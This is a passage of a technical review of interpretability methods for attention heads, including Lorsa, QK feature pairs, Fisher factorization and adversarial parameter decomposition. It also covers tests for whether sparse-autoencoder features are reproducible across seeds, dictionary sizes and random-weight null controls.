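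This result may not conflict with the factor of two to four that Jermyn and colleagues found, because the measurements differ. Jermyn and colleagues compared the number of active features at equal error, whereas He and colleagues compared the error with a fixed number of active units. A small difference in error can correspond to a large difference in the number of active units. Lorsa also selects its units after attention, so three heads that copy surnames on different occasions don't need three active units at once. Repeating the one-head test with features counted after attention would show how much of the factor remains.

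In the first two rows, layers with random and copied starting weights fit equally well, so the fit can't show which set of units is right if the two sets differ. OpenMOSS, the research group at Fudan University that maintains Lorsa, now strongly recommends copied weights in its documentation, *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*. This is sensible for training, but a unit that starts with an original head's attention pattern may be more likely to stay close to that head. Matching units across several random starts would show which ones are stable.

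### How interpretable the units are

He and colleagues compared Lorsa units with SAE features in Pythia-160M using an automated test. GPT-4o wrote a description of each unit from eight texts that activated it strongly, then used the description to predict the unit's activity on eight texts, half of them chosen at random. They tested 100 units and 100 features in each of the 12 layers and scored both the tokens where a unit was active and the earlier tokens it drew on. Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in 15.

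Lorsa units are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features. The test can't show that the model computes with either, because a description can predict the activity of an arbitrary mixture if it is regular enough.

The researchers then looked for units involved in particular tasks by removing a unit's output and measuring the effect on the prediction. They found counterparts of many known heads, including induction heads, name movers, successor heads and heads that suppress repeated words. Some units in Llama-3.1-8B attend to keywords on one topic, such as the presidency, from all later tokens in a sentence. The version He and colleagues published at ICLR in 2026 adds *subtoken induction heads*, which work with characters instead of whole tokens.

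### How Lorsa handles "36+62="

The most detailed example concerns addition in Llama-3.1-8B. When the prompt is "36+62=", six Lorsa units bring information about the two numbers to the final token. He and colleagues worked out what each unit responds to by plotting its activity over a grid of 100 × 100 possible sums:

| Number | Layer | The unit responds to |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 16 | Numbers from 27 to 43 |
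| 36 | 16 | Numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6 |
| 36 | 16 | Numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8 |
| 62 | 15 | Numbers from 38 to 63 |
| 62 | 15 | Numbers from 55 to 99 |
| 62 | 15 | Numbers ending in 2 |

Only 6 meets both conditions on the last digit of the first number, and 36 is the only number from 27 to 43 that ends in 6. The second number must lie between 55 and 63 and end in 2, so it must be 62. Each set of three units together identifies its number, although no single unit does.

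This shows that the six units carry enough information, but it doesn't show that later layers combine it by intersecting the conditions. The coarse conditions may also come partly from Lorsa's design. As with induction, Lorsa may have split up a single operation, since an original head in this model has 128 dimensions and could move an entire number at once. SAE features respond to strikingly similar conditions, as He and colleagues point out. But SAEs also describe everything with single directions, so the agreement may reflect an assumption that both methods make.

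What the units respond to also depends on the operation. In addition problems, the unit for "ending in 2" responds to the last digit of the second number. In subtraction it responds to the last digit of the smaller number, and in multiplication it responds when the second number is 2 or 12. Several other units respond to particular numbers in multiplication and division but have no clear role in addition or subtraction. Someone who tested only sums would describe the "ending in 2" unit too narrowly and miss the units used for multiplication and division.

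### How many units span several heads

He and colleagues' estimate that about 25% of Lorsa units are spread across several original heads is lower than their detailed analysis of Pythia-160M suggests. They estimated how much each original head contributes to each unit's output, averaged over more than a million tokens, and counted how many heads it takes to exceed 90%:

| Original heads needed | Share of Lorsa units |
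|---|---|
| One | about half |
| Two | about a quarter |
| Three | about an eighth |
| More than three | about an eighth |

By this count, about half of the units span more than one head, and roughly 25% span three or more. The result also depends on the threshold. If one head contributes 85% of a unit's output and another 6%, the unit counts as spread over two heads, although most people would assign it to the first.

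Averaging over texts has a similar effect. If one head supplies a unit's output in some texts and a second head supplies it in others, the unit counts as spread over both, even if they never contribute together. The estimate also lacks a null control, such as training Lorsa on an artificial layer whose heads have entirely separate functions and counting the units that still appear to span several heads. Without one, both 25% and 50% are hard to interpret as measures of attention superposition.

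### Limits of the replacement

Because units share QK weights, He and colleagues can't be sure that each unit can be understood independently. Units in a group often have related functions, but in some groups they have no clear connection. The method also replaces one layer at a time, so it can't identify a behavior that several layers carry out together.

The error that remains after training is larger for Lorsa than for SAEs of the same attention layers, as expected, since an SAE receives the vector it has to reproduce. But the two errors tend to be large in the same layers and on the same tokens, and to point in similar directions. The missing part may be very rare features, or computation that is not sparse at all. Most of Lorsa's units are already inactive, and adding more would not help if the missing computation is not sparse.

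Small errors matter more when researchers replace many layers at once. He et al. replaced every layer of a two-layer model with Lorsa and transcoders, and recovered a clear induction circuit. OpenMOSS has since extended this combination to Qwen3-1.7B, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026). The resulting tool lists the features that contribute most to where each Lorsa unit attends.

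### Learning pairs of query and key features

Multitoken transcoders can't explain why a head attends where it does, because they inherit its attention pattern. Jermyn and colleagues tried to fill this gap with *QK diagonalization*. One encoder computes features $q_i$ from the queries and another computes features $k_i$ from the keys. Each query feature interacts only with the key feature of the same number:

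$$\text{score}^h_{tj} \approx \sum_i m_{hi}\; q_i(t)\, k_i(j)$$

The weight $m_{hi}$ is how much pair $i$ contributes to head $h$. The formula is close to the one for collaborative attention, but its encoders keep most features at zero. A softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern, and training compares this pattern with the original.

Jermyn and colleagues could not get an accurate match with a reasonably small number of active features. In almost every variant, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding more features didn't help. When they trained on all heads in a layer together, the other features tended to cancel out, half raising the scores and half lowering them, which is also a warning sign in CP decomposition. The researchers suspect that pairs of single directions are the wrong form for attention, and they turned to pairs of larger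 subspaces. The induction features were often specific and readable, such as one for surnames and another for syllables in words that begin with C or K.

*Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a less restrictive method, in which any query feature can interact with any key feature. The researchers applied it to three layers of GPT-2 Small, with 2,400 query features and 2,400 key features in each. They first trained both dictionaries to reproduce the attention pattern instead of the query and key vectors. Many differences between these vectors affect only attention scores so low that the softmax reduces them to almost zero, but an ordinary SAE would still use features to reproduce those differences. They then removed as many interactions between features as they could while keeping the pattern accurate.

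With 12 heads, there are about 69 million possible interactions, and only 25,000 to 51,000 remained. Much of this reduction came from the 80 to 95% of features that had died during training, since removing a dead feature's interactions has no effect. Among the live features, the researchers could remove 80 to 90% of the interactions. They don't know whether attention uses so few features or whether better training would have kept more alive.

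In GPT-2 Small, head 10.0 is a name mover and head 10.7 is a negative name mover, but the same pair of features was the most active for both when they attended to names. Because the heads process the names differently, a decomposition based only on attention would group together heads with different functions. Other query features also led to attention on names, and they affected the heads to different degrees. The researchers suggest that this may explain why the model has so many apparently redundant name movers, since each could specialize in different contexts.

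### Explaining attention with features of the residual stream

The follow-up to QK diagonalization does not train a special dictionary for attention. Instead, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, expand each attention score into pairs of SAE features from the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues had done the same for one connection in the IOI circuit, but Kamath and colleagues also calculate which heads carry each connection between features. For a source feature with direction $v_s$ and activation $a_s$, and a target feature in the next layer with direction $v_t$ and activation $a_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

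$$a_s\, a_t\, \big(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\big)\, A^h_{ts}$$

This head loading applies only to one connection in one text. The researchers had also tried multitoken transcoders for this purpose, but they chose SAEs on the residual stream because errors from replaced attention layers accumulated until they dominated the explanation.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku reads about an Aunt Sally and later has to predict the word after "Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-and-uncle features from the keys of the heads with the highest loadings, about 3 to 10% of all heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. When the researchers also kept all other heads' attention patterns fixed, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many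 heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. This is stronger evidence for distribution across heads than a better fit, because it comes from changing the original model.

In another example, the model has to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attends from the color to "banana" when the two match, and another group when they clash. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also helped the model judge whether 18 + 5 = 23. A list of feature pairs would have separate entries for bananas and for sums, so it could miss that the heads seem to perform a general check for agreement. The weights show this generality even without features, since the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the heads that detect a match and mostly negative for those that detect a clash.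 Kamath and colleagues say that more work is needed to establish how general the check is.

Expanding the scores doesn't fully explain attention, because a token's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. The researchers can see when a feature lowers a score, but they have no automatic way to find the cases that matter. Another difficulty is that some attention has little to do with the current token. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) addresses this by splitting queries and keys into an average part and a token-specific part. Combining the average query with the token-specific keys shows which tokens a head tends to attend to regardless of the current token. In one example text, only a few pairs of features contributed much to the part of the scores that combines token-specific queries with token-specific keys.

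All these explanations inherit the errors of the dictionaries they use. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues traced the answer to features for "correct answer", but unexplained error hid how the model had computed those features. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents a method for finding query and key features without training a dictionary.

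## Splitting the parameters by their effect on the output

Sparse dictionaries and replacement layers explain a model through a second model, which adds its own errors. Researchers can instead alter the original parameters and measure how the output changes. Unlike factoring the weights alone, this also shows which weights aren't used on any text, because altering them doesn't change the output.

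### Texts that depend on the same parameters

Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, start by computing a *Fisher matrix* for every text $x$. If the model gives answer $y$ the probability $p_\theta(y|x)$, the matrix is

$$F(x) = \sum_y p_\theta(y|x)\; g_y\, g_y^\top, \qquad g_y = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y|x)$$

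The gradient $g_y$ has one entry per parameter and measures how the log-probability of $y$ responds to that parameter. The Fisher matrix combines these gradients over all possible answers. It predicts how far the model's output will move if someone makes a small change $\delta$ to the parameters:

$$D_{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \delta^\top F(x)\, \delta$$

$D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, which is zero if they are identical. Two texts have similar Fisher matrices if the same parameter changes disturb the model's predictions on both. The factorization approximates all the matrices with one set of components:

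$$F(x_n) \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} s_{rn}\; h_r h_r^\top, \qquad s_{rn} \ge 0$$

Each $h_r$ is a direction in the space of all parameters, and $s_{rn}$ is how strongly text $n$ depends on it. A text can depend on several components at once, whereas gradient clustering, an earlier method, assigns each text to only one group.

The formula is a CP decomposition of an array with one side for texts and two identical sides for parameters. By Kruskal's theorem, an exact factorization would be unique if the directions were linearly independent and no two components had proportional strengths across the texts. But the factorization is far from exact, leaving about 40% of the matrices' squared size unexplained with 512 components for a set of movie reviews. Matena and Raffel repeated the analysis from different random starts and matched the components between runs. The average cosine similarity was 0.85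 for the directions but only 0.61 for the strengths across texts, so a finding about a single component may depend on the random start.

In the 2026 journal version, they applied the method to SmolLM2-360M, a small open model, on four tasks. A full Fisher matrix for this model would have more than $10^{17}$ entries, so they stored a few compressed gradients per text instead. One component responded most to questions about losing weight quickly, and another to trivia questions about the year in which someone died. Human raters saw a common theme in the top texts of 78% of components for sorting questions by topic and 90% for trivia, compared with at most 3% of random groups of texts.

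A theme can fit a component's top texts and still poorly predict its strength on new ones. One movie-review component seemed to respond to praise for a named actor or director. Its average strength on its top reviews fell from 0.192 to 0.014 when Matena and Raffel had the reviews rewritten as negative, and to 0.094 when they had the names removed. But the component had zero strength on several new reviews that praised named directors and actors.

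The components also contain information missing from the model's answers. Without examples in the prompt, the model classified 63.8% of the movie reviews correctly. A simple vote among components whose top reviews mostly had the same correct label classified 88.7% correctly, close to the 91.6% the model reached with six examples. Matena and Raffel infer that the examples mainly adapt the model to the format of the task. But they used the correct labels to choose which components could vote. The result shows that the model's parameters already distinguish the two sentiments, but not that the examples work by reweighting these components.

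To test whether the model uses the components, they changed its parameters along one component's direction at a time. Predictions on that component's top texts moved 12 to 45 times as much as on random texts, depending on the task. For gradient clustering, the ratio was 4 to 33. The test intervenes on the real model, but the method almost guarantees its success because, by the formula for $D_{KL}$, predictions on texts where component $r$ is strong are sensitive to changes along $h_r$. The experiment mostly confirms that the approximation still holds after compression and for changes of a realistic size.

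In principle, such components suit the study of attention heads because each direction covers the weights of every layer, so the size of its entries for each head would give that head's loading. But Matena and Raffel grouped texts, not heads, and they warn against reading a component as a specific algorithm. A general component also tends to split into narrower ones when the researcher asks for more. The directions do not add up to the model's weights, so they don't divide the model into parts.

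### Weight matrices as sums of removable pieces

Parameter decomposition does divide the model into parts. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of *subcomponents*:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^\top$$

Each subcomponent is a rank-one matrix, so it reads its input along one direction, $v_c$, and writes along one direction, $u_c$. SVD also splits a matrix into rank-one terms, but here the directions need not be orthogonal, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns.

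Many such sums reproduce the same matrix, and the method chooses among them by removing pieces. For every token, a separate network estimates each subcomponent's *causal importance* $g_c$, a number between 0 and 1. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To enforce this, training multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\, r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

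If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays, but if $g_c$ is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The 2025 method, which draws $r_c$ at random, recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models.

Random masks mostly test average cases and can miss rare combinations that do great damage. *Adversarial parameter decomposition* (VPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues applied to their four-layer language model, therefore also searches for the most harmful masks. It minimizes five losses together:

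| Loss | What it penalizes |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most harmful masks the search can find |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance | The sum of $g_c^p$, so that few subcomponents count as important on each token |
| Frequency | Subcomponents that are important on many tokens, slightly more than in proportion |
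| Remainder | The difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the importance loss comes closer to counting the important subcomponents. The method treats the remainder as a piece with zero importance, so the masks can remove it too.

The frequency loss is included because two unrelated operations can sometimes add up to a single rank-one matrix. Suppose each operation is important on 250 of 1,000 tokens, and never on the same token. The importance loss is the same whether they form one subcomponent or two. The frequency loss adds $n\log_2(1+n)$ for a subcomponent that is fully important on $n$ tokens. That is about 4,484 for one subcomponent with $n=500$ and 3,986 in total for two with $n=250$ each, so training favors separating them. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this penalty largely by trial and error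 and don't regard it as a final definition of simplicity.

### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

The output must stay the same when only some of the unimportant subcomponents are off, as well as when all of them are. Checking only the case where all are off would be easier, but it would miss parts that cancel each other. In the two-head solution to the skip-trigram task, the copying head and the negative copying head cancel whenever "keep" is absent. Removing both leaves the predictions on those texts unchanged, so the easier rule would count them as unimportant there. Removing only one changes the predictions, so the stricter rule counts both as important.

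The easier rule would also accept pieces that are too narrow. Suppose part of a layer copies any vector in a plane, and a decomposition has one piece $aa^\top$ for every unit input direction $a$ in its training data. Each input needs only one piece, because $aa^\top a = a$. But if a mask also turns on the piece for a direction $b$ at 45 degrees to $a$, the output becomes $a + 0.71\,b$, which is wrong. Two pieces at right angles pass the test, although most inputs need both.

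The stricter rule thus discourages splitting general operations, which is common in sparse autoencoders. To check this, Bushnaq and colleagues trained VPD with between half and four times the usual number of subcomponents. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of features used by transcoders of the same model's MLP layers grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. The researcher therefore doesn't directly set how many subcomponents are used, though the number still depends on the weight given to each loss. For example, a weak frequency penalty tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do several jobs.

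A stable number of pieces also doesn't guarantee that each piece is unique. In the plane example, if inputs pointed equally in all directions, any two directions at right angles would work, and only the sum of the two pieces would be meaningful.

The choice of rule can matter a lot, as a short prompt shows. After "The princess lost", the four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents that could make this prediction with everything else off, and found six that raised the probability to 0.895. The six form two plausible pathways, one carrying the information that a princess is female and another predicting a pronoun after the verb. But when an adversary could switch the other subcomponents back on in any combination, the probability fell below 0.0005. When the search included such an adversary, it kept 150 subcomponents,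 and the probability under attack was 0.443. The six are enough when everything else is off, but they leave out most of what the prediction depends on, including whatever suppresses other continuations. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much published work on circuits has the same problem.

### A toy induction model

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) was the first step from the original toy models to transformers. It applies the random-mask method to a two-layer model with one head per layer. Each sequence contains a special token twice, and the model must predict the token that followed its first appearance. The researchers found this many subcomponents:

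| | Query matrix | Key matrix | Value matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second layer | 1 | 1 | 11 |

These results fit the expected induction circuit. In the first layer, the token to be copied attends to the special token before it. This attention depends on position, and fell from 1.0 to 0.09 when the researchers removed position information from the query. In the second layer, the final token attends to the token to be copied. Finding the right place takes only one direction in each matrix, but identifying one of 128 tokens takes several. On average, five of the 11 value subcomponents were active at once.

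The decomposed model's output was almost identical to the original's, but its attention pattern differed in the first layer, where the divergence was 0.385, compared with 0.002 in the second. The loss covered only the final prediction, so attention at irrelevant positions could change without increasing the loss. The model had one head per layer, so the experiment also couldn't test whether the method finds components shared between heads in a layer.

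### Decomposing a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a model with 67 million parameters and four layers of six attention heads each. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. About 205 of these, or 2.1%, had an importance above zero at a typical token.

They then measured how well the model predicts text with different subcomponents turned on. They also looked up how much of its training the original model had needed to reach the same loss:

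| Subcomponents turned on | Loss | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

With only the important subcomponents, the loss is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The original model had already reached 2.94 after 12% of its training, so the important subcomponents alone perform like a much less trained model. When one layer of GPT-4 was replaced with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features, the corresponding figure was 10%, although this measure also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

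The results are worse when the masks are chosen adversarially. After 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25 after 160, when the predictions bore almost no relation to the original ones. The search could alter each subcomponent only in proportion to how unimportant it was rated, so those ratings aren't reliable for every combination of subcomponents.

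Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. If a model stores more circuits than it has dimensions, each unused circuit adds a little noise, which normally averages out. An adversary can remove only the circuits whose noise pushes in one direction, so that the remaining noise adds up and changes the output. To make this harder, they required the search to use the same values of $r_c$ for all 128 texts in a batch. They hope for much more robustness than they achieved but have no principle for deciding how much is enough, so it's unclear how much of the divergence comes from harmless noise and how much from mistakes in the decomposition.

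### The QK circuit as a sum of pairs

To see how subcomponents can span heads, consider a layer's query matrix, which stacks the query matrices of all its heads. Query subcomponent $c$ reads the residual stream along one direction $v_c$ for the whole layer, but its write vector has a separate block $u_c^h$ for each head. Key subcomponents have the same structure, with directions $v'_d$ and blocks $u'^h_d$. Each head's weights are therefore

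$$W_Q^h = \sum_c u_c^h\, v_c^\top, \qquad W_K^h = \sum_d u'^h_d\, v'^\top_d$$

Multiplying the two sums gives the head's QK circuit:

$$W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h = \sum_{c,d} v_c\,\big(u_c^h \cdot u'^h_d\big)\, v'^\top_d$$

This model also rotates queries and keys according to the distance $\tau$ between the two tokens. With the rotation matrix $R_\tau$, the attention score becomes

$$\text{score}^h_{ij} = \sum_{c,d} (v_c \cdot x_i)\,\big(u_c^{h\top} R_\tau\, u'^h_d\big)\,(v'_d \cdot x_j)$$

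Only the middle factor differs between heads. It acts as the head loading of the pair $(c,d)$ at distance $\tau$, and it can be negative. The model's second attention layer uses 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so 720 pairs describe the attention scores of all six heads.

Without the rotation, the formula is a Tucker decomposition of the stacked QK circuits, with the middle factors as its core. Tucker components are not unique, so VPD's losses alone determine which directions it chooses.

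### Previous-token attention in several heads

In the second attention layer, query subcomponent 316 and key subcomponent 329 have the largest weights. They are important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens. If the numbers they read from the residual stream are also roughly constant, then their contribution to the score depends only on the distance between the tokens:

$$\text{contribution} \approx \text{constant} \times u_{316}^{h\top} R_\tau\, u'^h_{329}$$

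Bushnaq and colleagues found that in several heads this contribution is large for nearby tokens and weak or negative for distant ones, which is how a previous-token head behaves. It is strongest in head 1 (counting from 0), the layer's most typical previous-token head.

Removing query subcomponent 316 caused the sharp fall in attention to recent tokens across heads described earlier. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect on the average attention pattern. But removing 316 disables every pair that includes it, and at least one other pair has a different function. With key subcomponent 119, which responds mainly to punctuation and newlines, 316 directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Heads 0 and 5 attend to boundaries a few tokens back, while head 4 attends to some much further back. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore ran a second test on example prompts, subtracting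 only the contribution of the pair 316 and 329 from the attention scores. The attention to recent tokens disappeared in those prompts.

These interventions are strong evidence that one direction in the residual stream controls recent-token attention in most of the layer's heads. They are weaker evidence that the heads carry out a single operation together, because VPD's losses would be lower with one subcomponent whether or not they do. Suppose six heads attend to recent tokens for unrelated reasons, but their queries all read the same nearly constant direction $v$. Six single-head subcomponents $u^h v^\top$ would then be important on almost every token, for an importance loss of about 6 per token. Their sum is a rank-one matrix that also reads along $v$, so a single subcomponent can replace them, which reduces the importance loss to about 1 per token and lowers the frequency loss too.

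Such mergers may occur. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the number they read was strongly positive or strongly negative. One could test subcomponent 316 by removing its block in one head at a time. If each removal harmed different predictions and the effects added up, the heads would probably share a trigger but do different things. This would fit the finding that they copy largely different information.

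### A detector mainly in one head

Another query subcomponent in the same layer, number 308, responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems". It works with key subcomponents 218, which responds to "it", and 485, which responds most to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they make the verb attend to the earlier word in phrases like "it is" and "there is". The interaction is strongest in head 3, with a little in head 5 and almost none elsewhere.

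The example also shows how activity differs from causal importance. Subcomponent 308 is also active on "is" in "she is", but it usually has no causal importance there because neither key subcomponent has anything to match. The two cases would therefore look similar in a table that listed only activity.

The description of this detector is only approximately right. The verb often attends to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence, so the model seems to detect the two words without checking the grammar. The two key subcomponents overlap in function, and four value subcomponents tend to be important alongside both. One could remove the pairs separately to test whether later layers treat them differently. The evidence for this detector comes from the subcomponents' weights, the texts they respond to and their contributions to attention. It doesn't include an ablation like the one for subcomponent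 316.

Most query and key subcomponents in the layer have some weight in every head, but Bushnaq and colleagues call this weak evidence for distributed computation. The weight in a given head can be negligible, as in the detector, where subcomponent 308 has its largest weights in heads 3 and 5 and negligible ones in the other four. A subcomponent also covers the whole layer by default, and none of the five losses penalizes weight in additional heads.

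### Joining pieces across layers

Because each subcomponent belongs to one weight matrix, even a simple attention behavior involves at least four of them, one each for the query, key, value and output. Behaviors that span layers involve more. The 2025 method left the grouping of subcomponents to the researcher, who knew the right groups in its toy models. Bushnaq and colleagues add a clustering step that merges groups to minimize

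$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, \rho_i\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which group $i$ is important, and $\rho_i$ is its number of subcomponents. The first term favors fewer groups, while the second penalizes large groups that are important on tokens where only some of their members are needed.

The researcher chooses $\alpha$, which in effect sets how often two pieces must be important together before they merge. For two equally frequent subcomponents, let $q$ be the chance that one is important when the other is. Merging them lowers the cost if

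$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

With 10,000 groups, setting $\alpha$ to 20 merges pairs that coincide more than 75% of the time, and setting it to 60 raises that threshold to 90%. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully.

Clustering by joint importance also brings back the problems of correlation. Any two subcomponents that are important on nearly every token will tend to merge, whatever they do. The method also compares the importance of subcomponents only at the same token. In an induction head, the query works at the current token and the key at an earlier one, so the clustering could put them in separate clusters even though neither is useful without the other.

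One group does span two attention layers, with one value subcomponent from the second layer and two from the third. All three respond mainly to opening angle brackets, and they appear when the model closes the bracket in "< u , v >". Removing the relevant attention outputs of the second layer at "v" lowered the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, and removing those of the third lowered it to 0.02. Both layers are therefore necessary, but the outputs that Bushnaq and colleagues removed included many other subcomponents, so the experiment doesn't test whether the group works as a unit. Its members may be important together simply because the residual stream still represents the same bracket in both layers.

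Individual subcomponents have passed more direct tests. In the "princess" prompt, one output subcomponent in the last attention layer seemed to carry the information that the princess is female. Removing it from the original model changed the top prediction from "her" to "his", as expected. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited an MLP subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons so that it wrote the direction for the letter "o", and the model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They chose this task as a favorable case, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the edit.

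These results come from a model with 24 heads. The compute the method requires is a serious obstacle to using it on larger models. Based on its published dimensions, the network that estimates causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to decompose.

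## Tests that separate a working unit from a product of the method

VPD removes pieces of the model as part of its training, but most other methods return components that no one has yet tested on the model itself. Researchers still have to check whether those components are computational units. They can repeat the decomposition, run it where there is nothing to find, compare its output with a known answer, or intervene on the model. Most published tests are of SAEs trained on the residual stream or on MLP layers, so their numbers are only a rough guide for components shared between attention heads.

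### Other seeds and other data

An SAE starts training from random weights, which depend on a number called the *seed*. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and changing only the seed. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the two SAEs' features one-to-one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

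By this rule, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30%. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Features without a counterpart often had clear descriptions. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the feature nominally paired with it responded to fragments of longer words.

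The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, the smaller runs soon preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the reference did. But under the same matching rule, one type of SAE shared only 2.2% of its features with the reference at 5 million tokens, 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Preserving predictions well therefore doesn't mean that an SAE's individual features would stay the same with more data. These percentages may overstate reproducibility, because the runs seem to have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs in the paper, both features have the same index in their dictionaries, which would otherwise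 be very unlikely.

Features look more stable under a less strict matching rule. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For each feature, they estimated the probability that another run contains a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average was about 0.75, and most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the recurring features from the reconstruction did more damage than removing four times as many unstable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting such stability figures alongside reconstruction error.

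If a component spans several heads, its head loadings must also match across runs. Two runs might both produce a component for questions, but one might assign it to heads 1 and 2 and the other to heads 2 and 3. The runs would then reproduce the behavior but not the group of heads.

If a component recurs across seeds, it is not an accident of the starting weights, but every run can still make the same error. SVD returns the same wrong directions for the three-head table every time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data, so they can merge in every run.

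### Other dictionary sizes

If an SAE's dictionary listed a model's true features, a larger dictionary should contain the same features and perhaps some that the smaller one lacked. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. If adding a feature from the larger SAE improves the smaller one's reconstruction, the feature contains new information. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

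New features in the larger SAE usually had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller one. In one SAE with 1,536 features, 657 fell below this threshold when compared with every feature in an SAE half its size. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete as well as coarser.

The remaining features resembled ones in the smaller SAE, and some of those had split into narrower versions. Others resembled several smaller features at once, so the larger SAE had also combined features. It does this because the sparsity penalty favors having fewer features active at once. With three colors and three shapes, a small SAE can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine features, one for each combination, so that only one is active, but it then has no feature for "blue".

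To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE. It represented each direction as a combination of about four of its 2,304 entries. A feature for Einstein, for example, broke down into entries including scientists, famous people and Germany. Many features have recognizable parts like these, but the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the parts don't fully replace the original features.

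A component's loadings on attention heads can help to interpret a split. Suppose a larger dictionary divides an induction component into one component per copied word, all with the same loadings. The group of heads is then the same in both dictionaries, and only the description of what they copy is more detailed. If the new components involve different heads, the original group may have been a product of the smaller dictionary.

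### Models and dictionaries with nothing to find

A *null control* runs the same analysis where the structure in question is missing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of 100 features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activated the features.

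Trained weights scored higher than random weights in smaller models, but in the largest model their scores overlapped. The scores still carried some information, because they fell almost to chance when the researchers replaced a trained model's token embeddings with fresh noise at every position.

A random network has learned nothing, but it still turns the same token into similar vectors. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and that feature is easy to describe. This means a clear description can reflect a regularity in the text rather than anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens each feature responded to. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in random models they still responded mostly to single tokens. A component is therefore better evidence of learned computation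 if it depends on context in a way that no single token could explain.

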